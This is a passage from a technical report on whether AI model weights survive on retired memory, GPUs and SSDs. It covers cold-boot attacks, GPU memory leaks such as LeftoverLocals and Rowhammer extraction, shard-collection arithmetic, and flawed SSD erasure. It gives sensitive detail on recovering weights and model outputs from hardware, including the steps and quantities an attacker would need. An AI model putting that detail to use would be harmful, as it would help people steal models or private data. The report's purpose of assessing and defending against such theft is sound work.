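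The combining operation is XOR, so applying the same stream twice restores the original data. If an attacker reads the module in a second computer, that computer applies its own stream on top of the first. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016), in *Lest we forget*, found that on Intel's DDR3 systems the two streams together form a pattern that repeats every 64 bytes. Large parts of memory normally contain only zeros, and combining zeros with this pattern gives the pattern itself. The most common 64-byte block in the image is therefore likely to be the pattern, which the attacker can use to recover the rest of the data. For a computer with two memory channels, the attacker needs at most 128 bytes of known data, or 50 with some further mathematics.

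To check their method, researchers filled the memory with copies of the Mona Lisa and cut the power for two to five seconds. They recovered nothing from modules at about 30 °C. They recovered the painting almost perfectly from modules at −30 °C, but even those were blank after about ten seconds without power. In another test, they put a plastic sheet between two modules in the same computer and cooled only one. The recovered image had alternating bands of picture and noise.

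Intel's DDR4 scrambler is more elaborate. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues counted 4,096 different 64-byte patterns per memory channel, compared with 16 for DDR3, and the shortcut that had reduced those 16 to one no longer worked. But the patterns were still visible wherever memory held zeros, and a program could recognize them by fixed relationships among their bytes. Less than 16 MB of memory was enough to collect them all. The team then extracted the keys to an encrypted drive. Searching 8 GB took about 21 hours on an eight-core machine, so a 64 GB module would take about a week.

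Yitbarek and colleagues also measured how long the modules kept data without power. At normal temperatures, five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules lost a significant share of their data within three seconds. At −25 °C, they kept 90 to 99% of it through a transfer of about five seconds. These results are much worse for an attacker than those from 2008, but that is partly because the modules were not as cold.

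Soldering the memory to the board makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) presented a low-cost robot that chills and reads DDR1, DDR2 and DDR3 memory, including soldered chips. MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices rates the readout of memory chips as "Proof of Concept" (*TID-109*).

### Tests on DDR5

The firmware company 3mdeb has tested DDR5, the current generation of memory, at room temperature. Its first tests, reported in *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024), used one module of each generation. The DDR5 laptop module lost everything in under a second. The DDR4 module, a 4 GB Kingston, had 6% wrong bits after 10 seconds, 23% after 30 seconds and 46% after a minute. It took about two minutes to lose everything.

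The follow-up, 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), covers six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules at about 18 to 19 °C. The three DDR5 desktop modules lost all their data immediately, and the DDR5 laptop modules kept data for four seconds at most. Apart from the 4 GB Kingston, the DDR4 modules kept data only slightly longer. Even the 8 GB Kingston from the same product line lost its data almost at once. In *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), 3mdeb recommends waiting two minutes after a shutdown before leaving a computer unattended.

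These results are encouraging, but 3mdeb ran each series only once and did not cool the modules. Scrambling, rather than lost charge, could also explain the 50% errors in the desktop DDR5 test. The company switched off Intel's memory encryption for that test, but its posts do not mention scrambling. A scrambler that used a new stream at each start would produce the same error rate even if the cells had kept their charge.

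Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which 3mdeb could not test because the computer overwrites it all at startup. Overwriting defeats an attacker who restarts the server but, as Halderman and colleagues noted in 2008, it does not protect modules that the attacker moves to a machine that doesn't overwrite memory at startup.

### Memory encryption

Intel and AMD now offer real encryption of memory in their server processors. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, with a key that never goes into the memory module, so cooling a stolen module preserves only encrypted data. Yitbarek and colleagues concluded that this prevents cold-boot attacks, and calculated that a fast modern cipher could encrypt memory without slowing reads. But the protection works only if the operator has switched it on and it covers all of the memory. Intel's earlier SGX feature, for instance, encrypted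 only the regions that a program had requested.

Memory encryption is weaker against an attacker who can tamper with a running server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers exposed encrypted data with a device placed between the processor and a DDR5 module. AMD does not plan a fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope for this protection. The same autumn, KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, an attack on protected Intel and AMD servers that also needs access to the motherboard. The university says that data center maintenance staff could provide this access and that the attack leaves no trace. Like the planted devices RAND warns about, these attacks matter for a server that returns to service, not for a removed module.

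### Imprints from data that never changes

A memory cell that stores the same value for a long time can also retain it through slow physical changes in the chip, an effect separate from leftover charge. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann described this "burn-in" in papers from 1996 and 2001. Halderman and colleagues report that he advised against keeping a key in one memory location for more than several minutes. Moving a terabyte of weights that often would be much less practical than moving a 32-byte key.

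The clearest recent demonstration is on FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring the customer can reconfigure. Cloud companies rent them out and wipe them between customers. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that a wire that has carried a constant 0 or 1 slightly changes the speed of the transistors along it, and that the direction of the change reveals the old value.

In the laboratory, researchers held random values on 64 wires of a new chip for 200 hours at 60 °C. Every hour they timed a pulse through each wire. On the shortest wires, where a pulse takes 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the timing difference at the end was one or two picoseconds, enough to tell zeros from ones. They then applied the opposite values for another 200 hours and watched the transistors recover. Tests on F1 machines rented from Amazon also showed a measurable difference.

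Sixty-four wires hold eight bytes, and a 1 TB model is 125 billion times larger. The attacker has to know where on the chip each bit was and obtain the same chip before the imprint fades. *Chypothermia* (2026) adds that imprint and cold-boot attacks typically require the attacker to run code or load a design on the chip afterwards, which is difficult if the chip is broken. The paper proposes to avoid this requirement by measuring an extremely cold chip from outside.

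Even so, Drewes and colleagues name machine learning weights alongside encryption keys as data at risk. Most data in a computer changes too often to leave an imprint, but a deployed model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, possibly for months. A memory cell may hold the same bit until the operator restarts the server or loads a new version. Weights are therefore good candidates for an imprint, though none of this work recovers a model from the imprint in a DRAM module.

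### Raids, repair visits and parcels

An ordinary memory module that spends a day in the post without cooling has lost its data by the time it arrives. Modules that reach a dealer or a recycler have also lost theirs, which weakens the case for shredding them. Memory in a busy server is also warmer than it was in 3mdeb's tests, so it should lose data faster.

The danger is greater if attackers reach a server while it is running, as in a police seizure or an armed robbery. They would have to chill the memory modules before the power goes off, then read them or move them to colder storage within minutes. A technician replacing a module normally shuts the server down first, and the old module may well lose its data before the technician opens the case. Liquid nitrogen could in principle keep a module readable for a longer journey, but a thief would have to bring the nitrogen to the data center.

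A complete server remains at risk after its memory has faded, because it can fill that memory again. If its security chip releases the drive key at startup without asking for a password, the recipient can switch the server on, wait until the key is in memory and then carry out a cold-boot attack. Halderman and colleagues showed that this works against BitLocker, even if the computer was off when it was stolen. Removing the drives before shipment guards against this attack, whereas a week in storage has no effect on it.

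Some memory modules also keep their data by design. Non-volatile modules fit into ordinary DDR4 slots and serve either as storage or as a backup for DRAM. Some have a battery that keeps the memory refreshed or powers a copy into flash when the electricity fails. Yitbarek and colleagues warned that an attacker would not need to cool non-volatile modules before moving them. By contrast, 3mdeb found that a laptop's battery keeps the memory refreshed in sleep mode but not after a shutdown.

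Persistent memory modules look much like ordinary ones, so an operator has to identify them by part number. They can hold weights or keys for as long as a drive can, and need the same treatment as a drive before they leave the data center.

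## Whether a GPU still holds weights when it changes hands

A cloud company can pass a GPU from one customer to the next without cutting the power, or it can switch the GPU off, pull it out of the server and ship it to a depot. Researchers have repeatedly recovered one user's data from GPUs that stayed on, but nobody appears to have published a recovery of data from a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after the power went off.

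### Images left behind by other programs

An operating system prevents a program from reading what the previous program left in main memory. GPUs manage their own memory, and for years they did not guarantee this protection. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) tested an attack on AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards with up to 1 GB of memory. Their program, which needed only an ordinary user account, filled the card's memory with a marker value, waited for another program to close, and copied whatever had replaced the marker.

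The copied data had no labels or file names. The team recognized images because one of the four bytes in each pixel, the one for transparency, is nearly always 0 or 255. They still needed the width of each image. Neighboring rows of an image look alike, so the data almost repeats once per row. A Fourier transform, a standard way to find repeating patterns, gives the length of the repeat and therefore the width.

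The team used this method to recover all 29 of its test photographs, and still recovered 23 after adding so much noise that a person could barely recognize them. A Chrome window showing a Gmail inbox left 113 images in the GPU's memory, including ones of the account's address and senders' names. Adobe Reader left lines of text, and the image editor GIMP sometimes left almost the whole picture.

The team also simulated a cloud service in which a GPU is assigned to one customer's virtual machine at a time. After the victim shut down its virtual machine, the attacker started another on the same hardware and recovered 25 of the 29 photographs in full and two in part. The physical machine had to stay on between the two sessions, because restarting it would have reset the GPU and its memory.

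### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that the problem also affects language models. It examined local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU's processor, separate from the main memory that holds the full set of weights. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5 MB in total. The GPU loads small blocks of weights and inputs into this memory while it multiplies them. On the affected GPUs, another user's program could read what the last calculation had left there, with fewer than ten lines of code.

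Each run leaked about 5.5 MB. The test model had 7 billion weights in roughly 33 layers, which added up to about 181 MB per query. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker collected about 80 MB of weights. This is only about 2% of such a model, but it is enough to identify an open model, which the attacker can then download in full.
2. The attacker watched for the input to the model's last layer, which takes up only 4 KB and fits into local memory whole. Combining this input with the downloaded weights gave the model's answer.

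The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow. To simplify the demonstration, Trail of Bits had replaced one of the model software's multiplication routines with its own, which uses local memory in the more usual way. The attack works only while the attacker's program is running on the same machine as the victim's.

The company tested 11 devices from seven vendors. The table shows the position when it published its findings in January 2024.

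| Vendor | Affected? | Fixes by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Still investigating |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Software release in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA | None needed |
| Arm | No, according to Arm | None needed |
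| Intel | Not seen in testing | None needed |

Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA's GPUs may have been unaffected because earlier researchers had already found leaks in them. It also found that clearing memory is easy to get slightly wrong. One set of AMD drivers wiped local memory after each calculation, but as a separate job, so an attacker's program could enter the queue ahead of the wipe.

### When the driver clears memory

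NVIDIA's driver now overwrites GPU memory with zeros when a program releases it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced this process on an H100. Normally the driver uses the engines that copy data around the GPU to write the zeros. In confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the server's owner, it uses a dedicated security processor instead. The driver splits a large block of memory into chunks and signs the command to erase each one. The security processor checks the signature, writes the zeros and reports back.

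Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs the erase commands but doesn't encrypt them, so someone who controls the server can watch the wiping. They also found that nothing protects the message that reports a finished wipe, so the same person could alter it. They did not recover any data this way.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA paper, says that the GPU has to reset whenever an administrator switches confidential mode on or off. A lock then blocks all access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it, which NVIDIA presents as a defense against cold-boot attacks. The firmware also clears the registers and small memories inside the processor, and the GPU loses the temporary keys that encrypted its traffic. The secret key that proves the GPU's identity survives because NVIDIA burns it into fuses during manufacturing, but that key doesn't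 decrypt stored data.

These wipes require a working GPU. A GPU that fails during a request may never return its memory to the driver and may not complete a reset.

### Newer attacks on running GPUs

Wiping freed memory does not protect weights that are still in use. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, read another program's live data on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. They flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of memory, gained access to all of the card's memory, and extracted encryption keys and language model weights.

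The attack required error correction to be off, and the team found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with it off by default. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips on the board. Lin and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. Someone may eventually do so, because Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, flipped bits in a real HBM chip despite its undisclosed built-in defenses.

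An attacker who gets a raw copy of GPU memory can probably interpret it easily. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that common software places a model's weights in long, continuous stretches of memory and leaves them there while the model is in service. This regular layout shows where each layer begins and how large its tables are. The paper proposes scattering the weights around the memory, so that a copy is hard to reassemble without the software's own records.

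The server's main memory can also leak data. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers sent marked test prompts to a language model running on a GPU. They found nine of the sixteen prompts in main memory after one request and all sixteen after two more. Once the model's server program had ended, they found none in the areas they examined, so an operator should at least stop that program before another customer gets the machine.

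### Whether HBM is encrypted

The H100 does not encrypt the weights in its memory, even in confidential mode. The processor needs the weights in readable form, and confidential mode protects them by controlling which programs can reach the memory. The mode encrypts data only while it travels between the GPU and the rest of the server.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 does, but no cloud provider offered that GPU in confidential mode at the time, and the researchers did not test it. Jain and colleagues write that Blackwell, like the H100, only controls access to HBM, because encrypting it would slow down every read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists encryption for the links between GPUs and between the GPU and the processor. It describes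 weights in GPU memory as protected but does not mention HBM encryption.

The confusion may come from a different Blackwell product. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the RTX PRO 6000, confidential mode encrypts traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory." That memory sits outside the processor's package, where an attacker could more easily attach a probe to the wiring. Until NVIDIA publishes something clearer about HBM, operators should assume that it holds weights unencrypted. Many operators would have no encryption anyway, since Jain and colleagues report that most models run without confidential mode, which they say slows responses by about 10 to 20 percent.

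### After the power goes off

HBM stores bits as charge and needs constant refreshing, like any other DRAM. Most of the ordinary modules that 3mdeb tested at room temperature had nothing useful left after ten seconds without power. If HBM behaves similarly, its contents are gone before a technician removes the GPU from the server.

HBM may not behave exactly the same way, because its chips are stacked and designed differently. No one seems to have published a measurement of how long it keeps data without power. But its data would have to last thousands of times longer than it did in most of those modules to survive even an overnight delivery.

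Chilling the GPU first would give a thief more time, but the thief would still have to read the memory. Moving the memory to another machine is impractical because NVIDIA seals it in the same package as the H100's processor. Even the robot described earlier, which reads soldered memory chips, needs to reach a chip's contacts, and HBM's contacts are inside the package.

Restarting the GPU and copying its memory is more plausible, but the attacker would have to do so before the charge leaked away. The H100 runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware, so the attacker can't substitute firmware that skips a wipe. But Nertney describes the memory lock in connection with a change of confidential mode, which doesn't establish that every ordinary start wipes all of the HBM.

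The remaining option is to open the package and probe the memory directly. Gu and colleagues leave this attack out of their analysis because the layers are so dense that probing would probably destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing could recover weights even in confidential mode, but they are concerned with a GPU that is running. If the GPU is off, the attacker would have to finish this delicate work in the same short time, or keep the package extremely cold from the data center to the laboratory.

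Data that stays unchanged in memory for a long time can slowly leave an imprint, but nobody appears to have read one from HBM either. NVIDIA's sales material mentions sensitive data in the memory of returned parts, but no published experiment supports that concern for HBM.

### Why one shard does not run

Even if a shipped GPU did keep its data, it would usually hold only a shard of a large model. In the usual arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU has a slice of every layer. A layer's main operation is to multiply a table of weights, *W*, by a list of numbers, *x*. With eight GPUs, the software cuts both into eight matching pieces:

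*Wx* = *W*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *W*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub>

Each GPU calculates one term, and the GPUs add up their results before the model continues. A thief with one shard can calculate only one of the eight terms, so the total is wrong in the first layer. The second layer then starts from the wrong numbers, and after dozens of layers the output is useless.

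Some operators instead give each GPU several complete layers. A thief might then have layers 31 to 40 of an 80-layer model intact, but not the earlier layers that process the text first or the later layers that produce the answer.

A shard still shows the sizes of the tables and, in the usual arrangement, the number of layers. The 80 MB in the LeftoverLocals attack was enough to identify a model because there was a public copy to compare it with. A secret model has no public copy, but a shard might show that its developer started from an open model. A shard could also help a thief check whether a file offered for sale is genuine. It is unknown how much training a thief could save by starting from an eighth of the weights.

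### How many GPUs would make a full set

Suppose, contrary to the evidence, that every returned GPU kept its shard of the weights intact. Suppose also that the operator runs one model, split the same way across eight GPUs in every server, and that a thief receives returned GPUs at random. Each GPU the thief receives is then equally likely to hold any of the eight shards.

The first GPU always provides a new shard. The second does so with a probability of 7/8, so the thief needs 8/7 more GPUs on average to get a second shard. The third takes 8/6 on average, and so on, up to 8 for the last one. The total is:

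8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7

The thief therefore needs about 22 GPUs on average. Eight GPUs would yield all eight shards only about once in 400 attempts, while 38 would give a 95% chance. On average, the thief would have seven of the shards after about 14 GPUs and need about eight more GPUs to get the last one.

Putting the shards in order would be easy. If the layout didn't already reveal the order, a computer could try all 40,320 possibilities.

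At the rate assumed earlier, an operator with 100,000 GPUs returns about 900 a year. Someone who could copy the contents of every returned GPU would have 22 copies in about nine days. If HBM kept its contents, a corrupt depot could therefore assemble a model quickly, and splitting the model across eight GPUs would provide little protection.

A thief who sees only some of the returns is more limited by model updates, because shards of different versions may not work together. If a version stays in service for six months, the operator returns about 450 GPUs in that time, and the thief needs roughly one in twenty of them. (After a small update the old and new shards might still be similar enough to combine, but this would need testing.)

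Other departures from the assumptions also make the thief's work harder. If only half of the returned GPUs ran the right model, the average doubles to about 43. If some positions in the server fail more often than others, the average rises because the rarest shard takes longer to appear. Splitting the model more widely has a larger effect:

| GPUs sharing the model | Average number of returned GPUs needed |
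|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 22 |
| 16 | 54 |
| 64 | 304 |

In some cases, a thief could more easily get every GPU that a model ran on. If the model fits on one GPU, the thief needs only that one. An employee who knows each GPU's position in its server could pick out the eight needed for a larger one. If NVIDIA asks for a whole server back, all eight GPUs travel together, but the thief would do better to look at the server's drives, which can hold the complete model without power.

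## The 2011 San Diego experiments on erasing solid-state drives

Without power, memory modules lose their data within seconds or minutes, but manufacturers guarantee that new flash chips keep theirs for at least ten years. An operator therefore has to erase solid-state drives before they leave the building. In their 2011 paper *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the usual erasure methods and found that many left data behind.

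### How a solid-state drive stores data

Flash memory stores bits as electric charge trapped in insulated cells. The cells form pages, and the pages form blocks. In the chips the San Diego team studied, a page usually held 2 or 4 KB, and a block had 64 to 256 pages. A drive can write a single page, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To turn any 0 back into a 1, the drive has to erase the whole block.

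This makes it impractical to overwrite a page in place. The drive would have to copy out every other page in the block, erase the block and write everything back, and each erasure wears out the cells a little. So the drive writes the new version to an empty page. Its firmware keeps a map, called the flash translation layer, that links the addresses the server uses to the physical pages, and updates it to point to the new page. The old page still holds the old data, but the server no longer has an address for it.

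When empty blocks run low, the drive copies the pages still in use out of an old block and then erases that block. This process, called garbage collection, can also increase the number of leftover copies of data. After writing 1,000 small files to a drive, Wei and colleagues found up to 16 stale copies of some of them on the chips.

Drives contain more flash than their advertised capacity, to leave room for this copying. The drives in the study had 6 to 25% extra flash, and the server cannot read or write it directly.

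Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the operating system's index. Newer systems also send the drive a TRIM command, which lists the addresses no longer in use. According to *IoT Security* (2023), TRIM by itself only makes the space writable again, so the data may still be recoverable. The data disappears when garbage collection erases the block, and the drive's firmware determines when that happens.

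### Built-in erase commands

The team read the flash chips directly because it could not rely on a drive's report of what had been erased. It filled each drive with "fingerprints," 88-byte patterns that each contained a serial number, a checksum and a label for the file or pass it belonged to. After trying an erasure method, the researchers took the drive apart, connected its chips to a custom circuit board and counted the remaining fingerprints. The board cost $1,000 to build, and the team estimated that a simpler version would cost $200 and need only moderate skill.

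The team tested 12 drives, including three USB devices. Most drives of the time had a built-in command for erasing everything, and the manufacturer, who knows where the spare capacity is, should be able to make it work. Four of the 12, including the USB devices, did not support the command. An eighth of those that did support it encrypted its data, so the team could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the remaining seven:

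- Four erased their data reliably.
- Two worked only if their firmware had recently been reset. Otherwise they erased just the first address, although they did report the failure.
- One, Drive B, reported success and had erased nothing. A computer could still open its file system.

Wei and colleagues list three of the four drives on which the built-in command succeeded as encrypting their data, which prevented the team from judging other erasure methods on them. The paper doesn't explain how the team verified the built-in command on these three drives. The team may have found the chips blank.

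### Overwriting drives and files

The older method is to write new data over every address, often several times. This works well on hard disks, but on a solid-state drive the new data goes to different pages. The team overwrote drives up to 20 times and looked for the oldest surviving data. Two passes were enough on most of the eight unencrypted drives, and one was enough on Drive B. But Drive A still had about 1% of its data, or 1 GB, after 20 passes. On another drive, a commercial program using a four-pass US Department of Defense method left one fingerprint intact.

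The tests did not cover every combination, because each test destroyed a drive and some were very slow. Writing to every address once in random order took 58 to 140 hours on four of the drives.

The team also tried a degausser, a powerful magnet for destroying hard disks, on seven flash chips. All the data survived because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

Wiping a single file was much less successful. The researchers put 1 GB files on a drive, tried to erase each with a different method, and searched the chips for what remained. The ranges below come from repeated runs.

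| Method | Left on SSDs | Left on a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann, 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| Gutmann "Lite" | 0.02–8.7% | 84.9% |
| US Department of Defense, 7 passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Canadian police (RCMP) | 0.01–9.0% | 0–23.5% |
| Schneier, 7 passes | 1.7–8.0% | 0–16.2% |
| German VSITR | 5.3–5.7% | 0–9.3% |
| US Department of Defense, 4 passes | 5.6–6.5% | 0–11.5% |
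| British IS5, enhanced | 4.3–7.6% | 0–34.7% |
| US Air Force | 5.8–7.3% | 0–63.5% |
| US Army | 6.9–7.1% | 1.1% |
| Russian GOST | 7.1–13.9% | 1.1% |
| British IS5, baseline | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X Secure Empty Trash | 67.0% | 9.8% |

The paper summarizes the SSD results as 4 to 75%, though its figures go as low as 0.01%. The true amounts may be higher than those in the table, because most of the methods were tested on the same drive and a later method could overwrite data that an earlier one had left.

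Some programs instead overwrite the drive's free space after the user deletes a file. The team filled a drive with large and small files, deleted the small ones and overwrote the free space 100 times. It still recovered 79 to 87% of the data from an SSD and 53 to 64% from a USB drive.

Wei and colleagues proposed having the drive's firmware "scrub" a stale page by turning its remaining 1s into 0s, which destroys the data without erasing the block. Scrubbing caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell, but on denser chips, scrubbing one page always corrupted another, and on some models it damaged further pages. The team concluded that drives need built-in erase commands whose results a user can check.

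### Newer drives

In 2011, three of the seven drives that the team could check failed to carry out the erase command properly. Seven drives are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of NVMe drives, the faster type now common in AI servers, so we don't know whether the rate has fallen.

More recent evidence is scattered. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) used only software to recover 100% of the data after ordinary Windows and Linux delete commands. Recovery is not always this easy. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* warns that a drive's firmware may change the stored data whenever the drive has power, even if investigators block all writes to it.

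People also still use hard-disk methods to erase SSDs. *SSD Forensic* (2023) prepared its test drives with the 35-pass Gutmann method and described all earlier data as permanently gone. That is probably close to true for a whole drive, but the San Diego results for Drive A show that it isn't guaranteed.

Manufacturers have continued to find faults in their erase commands. NVMe drives can have a Sanitize command, which should reach every physical location that may hold user data. One version, block erase, resets the flash blocks. Intel (2022) and Solidigm, which took over Intel's flash drives, told owners of some models to use a different command. A fault in block erase on those drives could leave sensitive information in place before reuse, and someone with physical access might read it.

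The US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the fault, *CVE-2021-33082*, lists several of Intel's Optane drives for data centers, which use a different kind of memory from flash. Solidigm's affected models appear to include the 660p, a consumer drive, and the P4101, a data center drive. None of these notices gives the amount of data that survived.

Six months earlier, Intel (2021) had recommended block erase as a workaround for a different problem, in which many of its data center drives wrote information into a log file. The two notices don't contradict each other because they cover different drives, but an operator with a mixed fleet would need to check the advice for each model and firmware version.

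CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-47973* (2024) reports that a defect in how some Solidigm data center drives manage their spare flash could disclose information to an attacker. The record lists fixed firmware for each of the seven affected product lines but does not describe the leak.

Support for the commands also varies. In *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, a thread where users post their drives' capabilities, a Corsair MP600 PRO XT supports no version of Sanitize, while a Samsung 990 PRO supports block erase. Both are consumer drives.

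These notices show that faults still occur, but that manufacturers now look for them and publish fixes. The manufacturers found the Intel and Solidigm erase fault through their own internal work. A company that has published no such notices may not have looked for faults.

Checking a drive after erasure has become somewhat easier. Geldman and Hatfield, from the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, explain that a user can audit only the storage the server can reach, which excludes spare and retired flash. Even in the reachable storage, block erase can invalidate the error-correcting codes, so that every read fails. SNIA (2024), the storage industry's trade association, describes an addition to the NVMe standard that lets an erased drive return its contents despite such errors. This partly meets Wei and colleagues' call for a verifiable command, but it works through ordinary read commands, so it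 probably doesn't reach the spare flash.

*Security of IoT Device* (2022) describes reading every physical block as the most reliable way to check that a drive has been erased, but impractical because of the time and cost. An operator with thousands of identical drives could still take a few apart and check those as a sample.

### A 1 TB weight file on a 7.68 TB drive

The SK Hynix PE8110, a data center NVMe drive, has 1,024 GB of flash for 960 GB of usable space, according to TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the SK Hynix PE8110 HFS960GEETX070N SSD*. At the same ratio, the 7.68 TB model in that series would have about 8.19 TB of flash, including 0.51 TB of spare space. Suppose such a drive holds one unencrypted copy of a 1 TB weight file.

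Deleting the file leaves all of it on the chips at first. Without TRIM, recovery software can read it through the drive's normal connector until other files take its place. With TRIM, the drive usually doesn't return the data, and garbage collection removes it over the following minutes, days or months.

Next, the operator fills all the free space with new data. The server's current files then take up the full 7.68 TB, so remnants of the weight file can exist only in the spare 0.51 TB, which can hold at most 51% of it. If the teardown's gigabytes are the 1.07-billion-byte units that chip makers often use, the spare capacity is about 1.1 TB and the whole file could survive.

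In practice, much less would probably remain. A large file fills entire blocks, and after a TRIM the drive can erase them without copying anything out, so garbage collection is likely to start with those blocks. But nobody seems to have measured this for a weight file. If 7% remained, as in several of the 2011 file-wiping tests, that would be 70 GB of fragments. Smaller models are at greater risk, because a 100 GB file fits into the spare capacity several times over.

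A correct whole-drive erase removes all data, including any in the spare flash. A block erase takes seconds to minutes, according to SNIA. Overwriting the drive twice would take about two and a half hours at the PE8110's top write speed, and might still leave some data behind.

| Step | Left on the chips | Readable through the normal connector? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without TRIM | 1 TB at first | Yes |
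| Delete with TRIM | 1 TB at first, then less | Usually not |
| Overwrite the free space | Up to 0.51 TB, or 1 TB if the spare area is larger | No |
| Correct whole-drive erase | Nothing | No |
| Whole-drive erase with Drive B's fault | 1 TB | Yes |

### Reading chips outside the drive

Recovery companies also take flash chips off the circuit board and read them separately, a technique called "chip-off." A 2019 talk at the Flash Memory Summit, an industry conference, lists solid-state drives among the technique's common uses and describes the case of a 256 GB camera card that its owner had reformatted by mistake.

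The drive's controller spreads data across several chips, adds error-correcting codes and often scrambles the bits, so anyone who reads the chips must then reverse all of that. This was easier for the San Diego team because its fingerprints were simple to recognize and put in order. A thief would have more work with a real weight file, but the drive's own records may help. In the design that Wei and colleagues describe, the drive stores each page's server address next to its data so that it can rebuild its map at startup. A thief who finds those addresses can use them to put the pages back in order.

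If the drive encrypts its data, reading the chips is of no use without the key.

### Used chips inside new products

A flash chip from an old device can also be resold in a new one. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 cheap USB drives acquired as new, mostly from Chinese suppliers. They found user data on 75, or 12%. Two of these contained identical pictures, probably left from testing, so 73 appeared to have recycled chips.

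The data came from Android phones, smart TVs, printers and a voice recorder. One drive yielded 10,298 images, most of them private. The analysts found these files mainly with standard recovery software and did not have to remove the chips. Scratches, paint and odd stamps on a chip did not reliably predict whether it held old data, but the chips that did were clustered in batches from particular suppliers.

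Schneider and colleagues chose the cheapest drives, many at $2 to $4 each, and expect the problem to be rarer in better brands. Their results also don't show that chips from data center drives are recycled in the same way. Many of the recycled chips had a built-in controller, so the new owner could read them immediately, but server drives usually have a separate controller. A 3.84 TB Kioxia drive in TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Kioxia XD6 KXD6CRJJ3T84 SSD* has eight flash chips, so if it spreads data evenly, each chip would hold about an eighth of a weight file, in small pieces.

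However, the incentive to reuse chips is growing. Sozinov's *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year* attributes the rise in some contract prices to a flash shortage driven by AI data centers. A recycler who receives a dead server drive may now find it worthwhile to remove the chips before shredding the rest.

### Drives that fail before anyone can wipe them

A damaged controller, a broken power component or corrupted firmware can stop a drive from responding to erase commands while its flash chips remain intact. Such a drive normally goes back to the vendor, like other failed parts.

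The vendor's engineers are among the people best able to read the drive. Coastal Carolina University mentions a "Factory Access Mode" as an alternative to desoldering the chips, and a manufacturer would know how to use it on its own products. Repairing the controller or reloading the firmware may also restore the whole drive, with its files in order.

Besides the read-only fault that Meta found in its drives, Sanitize can fail partway. According to a 2018 Flash Memory Summit talk, the operation resumes after a power cut, and the operator can choose in advance whether a drive stays blocked if Sanitize fails. Keeping the drive blocked is safer, but it only stops access through the connector, and the data may still be on the chips.

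If a drive won't erase properly, an operator can try it in another machine, reset it or update its firmware. Two of the San Diego drives erased properly only after a reset. If none of this works, the operator can keep the drive under a media retention service and destroy it.

Returning a drive that holds weights may also be worth less than before. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix runs out of replacement SSDs*, the manufacturer has been refunding the original purchase price instead of sending new drives, while prices have doubled, so the refund covers about half the cost of a replacement.

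The other protection is encryption, with the key stored somewhere other than the drive. The encryption has to be in place before the weights are first written, because data already on a drive can't be encrypted once the drive stops responding.

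## Self-encrypting drives and erasure by destroying the key

On a self-encrypting drive, the leftover copies that the San Diego team found would be unreadable without the key. The owner can erase such a drive by destroying the key, which is called cryptographic erase. This method is very fast, but it relies on the drive's firmware to handle keys correctly, and researchers have found popular drives whose firmware did not.

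### A key that protects another key

A self-encrypting drive normally has two keys, and the owner adds a password or another secret. A well-designed drive works as follows:

1. The drive generates a random media encryption key, often 256 bits long. A dedicated circuit uses this key to encrypt everything the drive writes and decrypt everything it reads. The owner can't switch this off.
2. When the owner sets a password, the drive combines it with a random number and runs the result through a one-way function. The output is a second key, called the key encryption key.
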